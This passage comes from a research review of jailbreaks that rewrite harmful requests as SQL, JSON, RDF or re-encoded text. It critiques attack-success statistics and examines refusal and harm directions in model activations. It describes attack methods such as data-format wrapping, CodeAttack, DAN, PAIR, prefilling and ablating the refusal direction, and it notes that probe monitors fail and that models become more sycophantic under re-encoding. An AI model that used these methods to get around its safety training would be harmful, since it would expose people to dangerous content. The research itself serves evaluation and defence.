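A 1% chance of success per try becomes about 10% over ten tries, and a 5% chance becomes 40%. A 15% chance becomes about 80%, since 0.85 to the tenth power is 0.197. A format that succeeds on 15% of single tries could therefore have a reported success rate of 80% if one success in ten tries is enough to count.

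Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that one-try rates and any-of-*K* rates measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly, just as two-year survival under one medical treatment shouldn't be compared with three-year survival under another. The Claude table above has this problem because plain sentences got one try and everything else got up to ten.

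Yoosuf and colleagues also report the average number of tries that successful requests needed, which gives a rough idea of how much the extra tries contributed. If every request had the same chance of succeeding on each try, JSON's 17% success rate over ten tries would imply a 1.8% chance per try, and the successful requests would have needed 5.3 tries on average. They needed only 2.7. A few requests apparently succeeded easily in JSON while most had almost no chance, so the later tries added little. For Cypher, the same calculation gives a 16% chance per try and predicts an average of 4.1 tries, very close to the actual 4.2, so repeated rewriting probably contributed a great deal to Cypher's 82% success rate. SQL falls in between, with a predicted average of 3.8 tries and an actual average of 2.8.

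Because requests differ in this way, we can't be very confident in an estimate that plugs an average chance per try into the formula. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers. The average one-try success rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness. At high settings, more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and 49 tries were enough for many of them to succeed at least once.

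The same caution applies to the final benchmark in *StructTransform*. It has eight prompts for each of the 159 requests, and each prompt was tried once. Some prompts use a single format, and others combine a format with further changes. The average success rate was 47.6% across the eight prompts and the models tested, several of which had extra defences. When a request counted as a success if any of its eight prompts worked, the average was 93.5%.

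The eight prompts must succeed on heavily overlapping sets of requests, because each set contains nearly half of the same 159. Yoosuf and colleagues take the higher figure to mean that the sets are disjoint, which can't be literally true. The jump also doesn't require each format to have its own weakness. Eight independent tries, each with a 47.6% chance of success, would succeed at least once on 99.4% of requests, which is more than the observed rate.

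The six-point shortfall from 99.4% also supports few conclusions. If half of all model-request pairings had a 75% chance of success on each try and the other half had a 20% chance, the average would be 47.5%. Even with independent tries within each pairing, the any-of-eight rate would be only 91.6%, because many of the difficult pairings would fail all eight times. Differences between the prompts raise the rate instead, since one prompt that always worked would bring it to 100%. The two averages can't separate these effects.

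The results for o1 show the pattern on a single model. To save money, Yoosuf and colleagues ran four combined prompts in sequence, trying each new prompt only on the requests that had failed so far. The reported rates correspond to successes on 74 of the 159 requests, then 31 of the remaining 85, 11 of 54 and 8 of 43. Together the prompts succeeded on 78% of the requests, but the success rate at each step fell from 47% to 19%. The rate probably fell partly because the remaining requests were harder, but the prompts were also ordered from most to least successful on Claude, so the later ones may have been weaker.

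### The missing control

None of the three studies ran the comparison needed to find out what a format adds. In that comparison, the same model would rewrite each request ten times in ordinary English, to match the number of attempts made with the format, and the same judge would score the answers.

Sending the original request ten times would not be enough, because Yoosuf and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so an identical prompt would usually have produced an identical reply. All the variety came from rewriting, and the plain request was never rewritten. Rewording can weaken refusal even without a data format, partly because refusal depends on whether a request is phrased as a command, as *Mood Matters* (2026) found.

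When a model's answers vary, repeating the same request can eventually succeed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B. Their Qwen3 judge found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Checking only for refusal phrases gave 100%, because this also counted incoherent answers as successes.

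Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on the same model by sending 160 unchanged requests 50 times each. The figure for harmful requests is likely lower, since they judged many of the 160 to be harmless. They also used an unusually high level of randomness, and Llama 2 is a small model from 2023. Even so, both studies show that a one-try baseline can make a repeated attack look much more effective than it is, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unmodified requests as many tries as the attack gets.

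*StructTransform* includes a partial substitute for the missing control. It tested 29 other rewritings based on the work of Wei and colleagues, including encodings, and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate on Claude was 34%. SQL and Cypher had much higher rates with only ten tries, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain their results. All four data formats had lower rates than the 29 rewritings, and without a matched control there is no good evidence that they worked better on Claude than other ways of disguising a request.

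Llama 3.2 3B allows a closer comparison with plain language. PAIR, the automated rewording method that *GraphAttack* also used, succeeded on 77% of the requests with up to 25 tries. JSON succeeded on 84% and SQL on 87% with up to ten tries, and the original wording succeeded on 18% with one. This comparison isn't fair either, because PAIR had more tries and could use failed attempts to improve later ones. But persistent rewording in English succeeded nearly as often as the structured formats, which suggests that the format itself added fairly little on this model.

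### Tests on models from 2026

No study appears to have repeated the SQL, Cypher or data-format comparison on models released in 2026. In the closest study, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They compared 264 harmful requests in plain form with versions altered by known jailbreak methods. They scored each answer separately instead of counting a success if any of several tries worked, so unequal numbers of tries would not skew the comparison.

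The models gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the plain requests. The rate was 32.8% for "Wrappers and Schemas", a category of structured containers for requests, and 35.7% for role-play and templates. Encodings and small changes to the text raised the rate only to 12 to 15%. Structured prompts as a group therefore still seem to weaken refusal in some recent models.

Readers can't use this category to compare SQL with JSON, because Maple and colleagues keep the exact methods secret to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on the test. They also withhold each model's results by category. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests when all the methods were combined, so the smaller and older models may account for much of the 32.8%.

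The scoring is also a weak point. On a set of answers labelled by people, the benchmark's automated judge flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. At that false alarm rate, it would flag 37.9% of a perfectly safe model's answers, more than both the 11.1% and the 32.8%. The rate must have been lower in the full run, but nobody has published it for structured prompts. The threefold difference is more informative than either percentage, though it could also be inflated if the judge raises more false alarms on unusual formats than on plain text.

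Evidence on the newest commercial models is more indirect. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a family of fixed prompt transformations almost never worked on either Claude model. Attacks based on persuasion or on adapting to the model's replies produced 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 97% of those of Fable 5. The study did not test data formats, so it doesn't show whether SQL queries still get past current Claude models as easily as they did in 2024.

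## Whether safety carries over to a new format as well as ability does

A low attack success rate may reflect poor comprehension instead of good safety training, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's confused answers to Base64 requests showed. If a model understands a share *c* of the harmful requests in some format and gives harmful answers to a share *h* of those, its attack success rate is *c* × *h*. A model that understands a fifth of the requests and answers half of those would score 10%. A model that understands all of them and answers 15% would look worse, although it is much more reliable at refusing the requests it understands.

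To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure both how useful and how safe a model is in the new format. He and Wang did not measure both for RDF, nor did Yoosuf and colleagues for SQL and JSON. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, but for a simple rule-based re-encoding of ordinary text, not structured data.

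### Four measurements

Li and colleagues call the re-encoding T. It is reversible, so T⁻¹(T(x)) = x for any text x, and it applies the same fixed rule throughout. They designed it to look unlike ordinary language while staying easy to decode. For each model they measured:

- Uₒ and Uₜ, the average task scores on the original questions and on the re-encoded ones
- Aₒ and Aₜ, the rates of harmful answers to the original requests and to the re-encoded ones

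The models also answered in the re-encoded form, and Li and colleagues decoded the answers before scoring them. If safety carries over as well as ability does, a model whose task score Uₜ stays close to Uₒ should also have a harm rate Aₜ close to Aₒ. Task scores and harm rates are measured on different scales, so the comparison is between how much each one changes.

The task scores came from 100 questions from each of three standard tests: MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (maths word problems). The 100 harmful requests came from AdvBench. An answer counted as harmful only if two judge models both rated it at least 3 out of 5. A person who checked GPT-4.1 mini's 100 answers to the re-encoded requests reached the same verdict as the judge models on 96 of them.

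The models first had to learn the re-encoding. Li and colleagues taught it to five of them by fine-tuning (further training) and to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet with examples in the prompt. This step matters because a study that measured only harm would have given GPT-4.1 mini a perfect safety score before fine-tuning, when it gave no harmful answers but also scored zero on all three tests in re-encoded form.

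### Task scores mostly held while refusals did not

These are the results for the fine-tuned models, with the score on ordinary text first and the score on re-encoded text second:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63% → 53% | 89% → 90% | 83% → 88% | 13% → 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% → 37% | 57% → 72% | 63% → 64% | 4% → 68% |
| Gemma 7B | 37% → 28% | 79% → 65% | 55% → 55% | 19% → 70% |
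| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% → 40% | 75% → 68% | 75% → 5% | 4% → 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 29% | 75% → 69% | 53% → 54% | 80% → 78% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 9.7 points lower on MMLU and 1 and 5 points higher on the other two tests, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Mistral's rate could not rise much because it already answered most harmful requests written in ordinary English.

Fine-tuning also changed how the models handled ordinary text, which makes some of the losses look smaller than they were. GPT-4.1 mini scored 79% on MMLU before fine-tuning, so its 53% on re-encoded questions is a loss of 26 points from the original model. Its rate of harmful answers in plain English also rose from zero to 13.3%. Even measured against the original model, task scores fell much less than the rate of harmful answers rose.

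Harmful requests are usually open-ended, so exam questions are an imperfect comparison. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the 100 AdvBench requests as harmless ones of similar length and structure, such as a request for a how-to article on protecting endangered species. GPT-4.1 mini fulfilled 99.0% of these in plain text and 98.3% in re-encoded form. Qwen's rate fell only from 85.3% to 83.7%, although its maths score had dropped sharply. This is the study's strongest evidence because the harmful and harmless tasks differ in little besides intent.

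The two models that learned from examples in the prompt had smaller increases in harm. Gemini 3 Flash's harm rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its test scores changed by 7.3 points on MMLU, 2.0 on GSM8K and not at all on ARC. Claude 4 Sonnet's harm rate rose from 0% to 12%. Its MMLU score fell more than its other scores, and Li and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude withholding an answer or asking for clarification.

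The effect also appeared with other re-encodings and on HarmBench, where GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 20% to 67%. It was much weaker in a test with three-turn conversations, where Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 13.3% to 18.7%. Without a matching set of harmless conversations, it is hard to know whether the model refused more reliably or just failed to follow the re-encoded text.

### How much came from harmful training examples

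A tenth of the material used to teach the models the re-encoding consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. This seriously complicates the results so far, because some of the models' behaviour may have come from being shown harmful answers in the new form.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with only harmless material on four models:

| Model | Ordinary text | Re-encoded, harmless examples only | Re-encoded, a tenth harmful |
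|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.7% | 40.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 17.3% | 49.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 11% | 43.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 28% | 12.0% |

The first column comes from the harmless-only runs. All four models gave more harmful answers in the re-encoded form even without harmful examples, so those examples alone don't explain the gap. For Gemini, though, most of the headline increase depended on them. Claude gave fewer harmful answers when they were included, perhaps because they made the prompt easier for the model or an outside filter to recognise as an attack. The paper reports no harmless-only run for GPT-4.1 mini, so its 74.3% is best read as the combined effect of the re-encoding and the harmful training data.

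Fine-tuning seems unlikely to have weakened Llama's safety training in general, since the model's rate of harmful answers in ordinary text was low. A further experiment makes this explanation even less likely. Adding plain-text refusals to the fine-tuning data barely changed the rate of harmful answers in re-encoded text, which went from 40.3% to 38.3%. Adding the same refusals in re-encoded form cut that rate to 8.3%, with little change in task scores.

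The size of the gap also depends a good deal on whether the model restates a request in plain text before answering. During fine-tuning, the models learned to do this for harmless requests, but the harmful examples had no such step. When Li and colleagues removed the step everywhere, Llama's harm rate hardly changed (41.3%). When they required it everywhere, the rate fell to 14.3%, because the request was now in a form that the original safety training covered.

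### When the text becomes too noisy to read

If comprehension limits harm, making the re-encoded text harder to read should eventually reduce harmful answers. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B by adding random errors to the text:

| Errors | ARC | GSM8K | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% deletions | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| 15% deletions | 14% | 41% | 52% |
| 20% deletions | 5% | 19% | 18% |
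| 40% deletions | 1% or less | 1% | 1% |
| 5% insertions | 60% | 60% | 66% |
| 15% insertions | 14% | 35% | 58% |
| 20% insertions | 3% | 10% | 61% |
| 40% insertions | 1% | 0% | 36% |

With deletions, harmful answers fell as the model lost the ability to do the tasks, but they fell later than the science scores. Substituting characters had a similar effect. A model can therefore be unable to answer exam questions in a format but still understand a harmful request in that format well enough to help with it.

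This is clearest with insertions. At 40%, Llama got almost none of the science or maths questions right but still gave harmful answers to 36% of the requests. Insertion keeps all the original characters in order, so the model may still be able to follow the general meaning after losing the details.

To check that these answers weren't gibberish, people read the model's responses at 30% insertions. They judged 37% of the answers to harmful requests coherent and on topic, compared with 28% for the matched harmless requests. With 100 requests in each group, a difference of nine points could easily be due to chance. The model had lost much of its ability to follow instructions of either kind, and there was no sign that it answered the harmful ones less well.

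There is no single comprehension score below which a format becomes safe. A model that scores low on a hard test may still be able to follow a simple request, so a control for requests rewritten in a new format should be about as difficult as the requests themselves.

### Flattery and social bias

Safety training is one part of how developers shape a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues also tested whether models agreed with a user's stated opinion when it contradicted the reference answer, and whether they relied on stereotypes when a question gave too little information to answer it.

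Gemini 3 Flash sided with the user 52.0% of the time in ordinary text and 68.7% in re-encoded text. For fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, the rates were 56.0% and 70.3%. Stereotyped answers rose from 2.0% to 15.7% for Gemini and from 7.3% to 28.7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

These results suggest that the problem extends beyond refusal, but they are less convincing than the results on harmful requests. The correct answer to the stereotype questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model that reads less accurately will miss this more often, and some of its wrong answers will match a stereotype by chance. The increases are also closer in size to GPT-4.1 mini's 9.7-point loss on MMLU, so a loss of ability could explain more of them.

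### From re-encoded characters to RDF

Li and colleagues note that they tested only character-level encodings in a controlled setting, and they call for tests of more natural transformations. They do not conclude that a model able to read RDF will also answer harmful requests written in it.

RDF differs from the study's re-encoding in three ways. Decoding the re-encoded text recovers the original request exactly, whereas triples keep only part of it. The re-encoding was new to the models, but pretraining data very likely contains plenty of RDF, JSON and SQL, and safety training may contain some too. The models in the study also replied in the re-encoded form, whereas answers to SQL or RDF prompts are usually in ordinary language or code. In Wei and colleagues' Base64 experiments, encoding the answer as well as the request made a large difference.

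The study shows that ability can carry over to a new form of text without safety carrying over equally well. This makes the high success rates reported for RDF and SQL easier to believe, but the study doesn't give a rate for either format. To measure the rate for RDF, researchers would have to give models matched harmful and harmless requests in RDF and record how often the models fulfil each kind.

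### How well models read graphs and data files

Existing benchmarks provide part of the information such a study would need. They test whether a model can correctly answer plain-English questions about data it is given.

Graphs were fairly hard for older models. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on knowledge graphs with 200 edges, written in five formats. Average accuracy was 42% for plain JSON, 35% for RDF in Turtle syntax and 34% for JSON-LD. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with Turtle, Llama 3.3 70B with JSON, and GPT-4o mini with a simple list of edges. The tasks included counting connections and finding the shortest path between two countries, which is much harder than reading a request made of a few triples.

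*Questionnaire meets LLM* (Nguyen, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found smaller differences between formats when testing GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on survey data in six formats. Turtle was the best format for finding people who met a numerical condition. It fell furthest behind the best format on looking up one person's answer, where GPT-5 mini scored 66.6% with Turtle and 75.4% with HTML.

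The most relevant benchmark is in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026), which tests six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same facts in seven formats. These include four kinds of RDF, the query language Cypher and ordinary prose. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The best and worst formats differed by 0.234 on questions that need one triple and by 0.036 on questions that need three.

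The larger gap may reflect how relations were named more than syntax. The JSON-LD and RDF/XML versions used Wikidata's codes for relations, such as P17, while the other formats included readable names, such as "country". N-Triples was among the best formats despite being the longest. The smaller gap is also hard to interpret, because the three-triple questions came from a different collection in which the graph often lacked the answer, and scores were low in every format.

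For RDF requests, this suggests that readable names matter more than the choice between Turtle and XML. If a recent model gives few harmful answers to clearly labelled triples, trouble reading the syntax is probably not the reason. But these benchmarks measure only part of comprehension, because their questions are in plain English. A model given a request entirely in triples also has to work out that someone is asking for something.

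Format affects weaker models more than strong ones. Canedo found that the gap between formats was 2.6 times as large for mid-tier models as for the strongest ones. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) tested models on problems about simple graphs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B reached 88% accuracy in all but one of the syntaxes, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 34% in JSON, its best format. Small models are therefore the most likely to look safe in an unfamiliar format because they can't read it.

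### Are larger models more exposed?

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models gain abilities that safety training may not cover. Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that this gap can widen as models get better at reasoning. A larger model should understand more requests, which raises *c* in the formula above. Its attack success rate will then rise unless better refusals lower *h* enough to compensate.

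There is good evidence that *c* rises. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to science questions and measured how much the models' scores fell. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Success at decoding the text correlated strongly with answering correctly (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku could not. These results measure usefulness, so they don't show that the larger models refused less often.

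Zou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the claim about exposure. Their attack succeeded on 88.9% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 92.9% with the 70B version, counting a request as a success if any query style worked. They conclude that larger models are no better defended and may be at greater risk.

This is weak evidence of greater risk. The difference is about 21 of the 520 requests. The larger model also refused slightly more often (4.4% against 2.9%), so weaker refusal doesn't explain the increase. Only answers with the highest harmfulness rating counted as successes, so the 70B model may simply have written more complete answers. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, had a success rate of only 73.6%, so the rate changed much more between versions than between sizes.

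Other comparisons point in different directions:

- In the tests by Yoosuf and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to JSON and SQL requests somewhat more often than the 90B version did.
- In Li and colleagues' study, harmful answers to re-encoded requests rose to 67.7% for Llama 3 8B and 63% for Llama 3 70B, so size made little difference once both models had learned the re-encoding.
- *JailBound* (2026) found that mid-sized models were the most exposed in three families. The 14B model had the highest success rate in Qwen2.5, the 9B model in Qwen3.5, and the 12B model in Gemma.
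- *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that vulnerability fell steeply with size in the Llama and Qwen families.

The last of these studies used public jailbreak templates, which are not necessarily structured data. The templates multiplied every model's odds of giving a harmful answer by about 5 to 18 (an increase of 1.7 to 2.9 in log-odds). A model that answered 5% of plain harmful requests would answer 22% to 49% of them with a template. Larger models could therefore be safer than smaller ones and still become much less safe when the form of a request changes.

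If comprehension improves with model size before refusals catch up, that would explain a peak in vulnerability among mid-sized models, but nobody has tested that explanation. Parameter count is also a poor guide to vulnerability because developers change the safety training and surrounding filters between versions.

Li and colleagues also tried newer commercial models. GPT-5.3 Instant gave harmful answers to 1% of the re-encoded requests. It refused 70% in plain English and another 26% in re-encoded form. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty refusals to the re-encoded prompts. Li and colleagues attribute these to filtering by the provider and therefore left both models out of their results. The paper gives no task scores for any of the three models, so the refusals could come from detecting harmful requests or from rejecting anything written in the re-encoding, including harmless questions.

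## What the model represents when it fails to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request written as triples, it may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have done so and answered anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, but with open models they can check the activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Nobody appears to have published such measurements for RDF, so the evidence comes from studies of rephrased sentences, code and multiple-choice questions.

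### Three explanations

The main explanations make different predictions about two signals in the activations. A harm signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a refusal signal separates requests the model refuses from those it answers.

| Explanation | Harm signal | Refusal signal | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised harm: the model can act on the triples but does not register them as harmful | Weak | Weak | Making the harm plainer |
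| Missing trigger: the model registers the harm, but refusal also depends on some feature of ordinary requests that triples lack | Strong | Weak | Adding that feature |
| Competing task: an instruction to parse a graph or write code outweighs refusal | Can be strong | Weak, or strong at first and then lost | Changing the instruction and keeping the triples |

More than one of these explanations could be true, even for the same model, and some results fit several of them. In the re-encoding study by Li and colleagues, restating a request in plain text before answering made harmful answers much rarer. The restatement may have made the harm easier to recognise, or it may have restored the familiar form that triggers a refusal.

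### The refusal direction

Most of this research builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group, at one layer and one token position. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

**r** = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

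Researchers measure how far a new request points in this direction by scaling **r** to length 1, which gives **r̂**, and computing the projection **h** · **r̂**, where **h** is the request's activation. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then **r** would be (2, 0) and **r̂** would be (1, 0). A request with the activation (2.5, 4) would have a projection of 2.5, which is closer to the harmful average's projection of 3 than to the harmless average's projection of 1. Some studies instead report the cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the length of **h** and so always falls between −1 and 1.

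Arditi and colleagues also showed that the direction affects behaviour. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Subtracting the activations' projection onto **r** at every layer and token made the models refuse far less often and produce unsafe answers. Adding **r** made them refuse harmless instructions.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although steering a model along any of them had a similar effect. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) removed a refusal direction from four open models that reason at length before answering. Harmful answers became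 more common, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30%.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In the original definition, the difference between the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including harmful instructions that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They examined the model's representations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the harmful instructions that the model answered resembled other harmful instructions.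 By the end of the prompt, they resembled harmless instructions that the model answered. The wrongly refused harmless instructions showed the opposite pattern.

This gave Zhao and colleagues a harm direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. To check that the two have different effects, they asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. Models normally answer "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides.

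Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, as expected if a trigger were missing. These jailbreaks used persuasion, prompt templates and strings of added text, not data formats. Other studies have since found the same split in different settings. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied a jailbreak that writes the start of the model's answer for it. A monitor based on the harm signal in Qwen2.5 1.5B caught every harmful prompt under attack, with no false alarms. But adding the harm direction to the activations did not restore refusal well. At the best settings, the model refused between 71% and 83% of harmful prompts, but also 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

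Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured where the two directions part, as groundwork for a training method that ties them together. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the directions are most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. They then examined successful jailbreaks at layer 27 and found three patterns:

- DAN, a role-play prompt, left the harm signal active but suppressed refusal.
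- PAIR, the automated rewording method, suppressed the harm signal but left refusal active.
- CodeAttack, which places a request inside a program, suppressed both, and its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

Of these attacks, CodeAttack is the closest to a request written as data, and its result is consistent with the model failing to recognise the harm in the prompt. Some harm signal did appear once the model began to answer. Over the first 32 tokens, answers to CodeAttack prompts separated from harmless answers, though less strongly than answers to DAN and PAIR prompts did.

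This evidence is suggestive but limited. Chua and colleagues derived the prompt directions from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary chat prompts, and read the harm signal at the last token of the instruction. In a CodeAttack prompt, that token may belong to the surrounding program, so the measurement could miss a strong harm signal elsewhere in the prompt. The comparison also lacked harmless requests in the same code wrapping, which would have shown whether code shifts any prompt towards the harmless side. More broadly, the PAIR jailbreaks succeeded although the refusal signal was active, so a high projection does not guarantee that the model will refuse.

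### The same request in eight grammatical forms

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues tested both the harm signal and its link to refusal, though they varied English grammar instead of data formats. They took the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors and their 100 harmless counterparts, all phrased as commands, and had a Llama model rewrite each in seven other forms: four kinds of question (present, past, future and passive), a statement, a conditional and a noun phrase. For example, "Explain how to bake rye bread" might become "How did people bake rye bread?" or "If someone wanted to bake rye bread, how would they do it?"

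They gave the harmful requests to 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted a request as successful if any of ten tries produced a harmful answer. Every model did worst on conditionals, which had a higher success rate than commands by margins ranging from 15 points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 points for Apertus 8B.

Klerings and colleagues then built a harm probe, a simple classifier of activations. For each request, they averaged the activations over all tokens at each layer. The probe labelled a request harmful if, across the layers, these averages were more similar to those of the average harmful command than to those of the average harmless one. They built the probe from 70% of the commands and tested it on the remaining requests in all eight forms. Its accuracy stayed around 70% in every form, while the attack success rate varied widely. They concluded that the models still represented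 the harm and that something else was preventing refusal.

To find out what, they studied a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active on any input. They searched the first five layers for features that would increase the refusal signal at layer 15 and were more active for commands than for conditionals. The most effective was a feature in layer 5 that had been automatically labelled as relating to imperative verbs and commands.

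When Klerings and colleagues amplified the feature, Gemma refused all 97 harmful requests it had previously answered across the seven other forms. Amplifying random features by the same amount turned only 18% of the answers into refusals. Amplifying similar features, labelled as relating to instructions, restored refusal in 97% of cases in Qwen2.5 7B and 98% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Amplifying Gemma's feature also made it refuse 49 to 66% of the harmless counterparts it had previously answered, depending on the form. But command phrasing alone doesn't cause refusal, since three larger models almost never refused 60 everyday requests phrased as commands. Turning the feature down was much less effective than amplifying it, and Gemma gave harmful answers to only 8% of the commands it had previously refused. Klerings and colleagues therefore describe refusal as depending on both harmful content and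 command phrasing.

This is the best evidence for a missing trigger, and the researchers' retraining experiment with more varied phrasing also supports that explanation. But the contrast between 100% and 18% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose both the feature and its strength because they raised the refusal signal, so the feature was very likely to beat random ones. A stricter control would use features that raise the refusal signal just as much but are unrelated to grammar.

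This result doesn't carry over directly to graphs. AMR can mark a command and RDF can't, so a model that depends on command phrasing should refuse AMR more often. GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen did so in He and Wang's AdvBench results, but Llama refused RDF more often. In English, Gemma answered only 2 of the 100 harmful requests phrased as statements, compared with 24 phrased as conditionals. If statements in English are nearly as safe as commands, the lack of a command can't fully explain why models answer requests written as RDF.

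### What a 70% probe can show

Half of the test requests were harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The harmless counterparts cover the same subjects as the harmful requests, so the probe can't succeed just by recognising a topic such as weapons or medicine. Its accuracy of 70% therefore suggests that the activations carry some information about harm.

But the probe is still wrong about three requests in ten, and these may be the ones the model answers. Gemma answered 24 of the 100 conditional requests. If the probe missed the harm in 30 of those 100, all 24 could be among them. The model would then have failed to represent the harm in every conditional request it answered, even though the probe's average accuracy was the same for every form.

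This objection is weaker for models that answered more requests. The 71-point rise for Apertus 8B means at least 71 of the 100 conditional requests succeeded. If a probe missed 30 of the 100, the model would still have answered at least 41 requests that the probe detected as harmful. A missing trigger is then the better explanation for many of the failures, though measuring the probe's accuracy separately on answered requests would be more convincing.

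A probe can also classify requests accurately by picking up on something other than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated harmful from harmless requests with at least 98% accuracy on data like their training data. On harmful requests from other datasets, accuracy fell below 45%, and in some cases almost to zero. A simple classifier that used only words and short phrases, with no access to activations, did nearly as well as the probes on data like the training data.

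Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that a request to make a weapon became one to make bread. The probes labelled only 8 to 37% of these requests correctly as harmless. Rewording the requests to remove the original phrasing brought accuracy back to 83–100%. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of harmful test requests. They also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

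The probe in *Mood Matters* is less open to this criticism because its harmless examples closely match the harmful ones and it remained accurate when the phrasing changed. Alarming words could still explain part of that accuracy, since most of them probably remain when the grammar changes. They would often appear in a graph's labels too. Whether or not the model represents the harm, a probe might therefore succeed on triples by detecting these words, or fail because triples lack the sentence patterns it learned.

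### When the task competes with refusal

The strongest evidence for a competing task comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, once with four possible answers and once without. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they usually refused without the answer options. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

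In Llama, the refusal signal was about a third as strong in the multiple-choice version. Questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 when open-ended and about 0.035 when multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. The difference was much smaller and noisier in Qwen.

Epifantsev and colleagues found that the instruction to reply with a single letter caused most of the change. Nearly all of Llama's refusals began with the word "I", so the researchers measured refusal by the probability of that word. It fell from about 50% when the prompt listed the options without demanding a letter to about 5% when the prompt demanded one. The content and the list of options were the same in both prompts, so they can't explain the difference.

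Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Disabling the ten heads that contributed most to choosing a letter raised Llama's probability of starting with "I" from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The ten heads therefore seem to compete with refusal, but disabling such heads restored only a little of it in Llama and none in Qwen.

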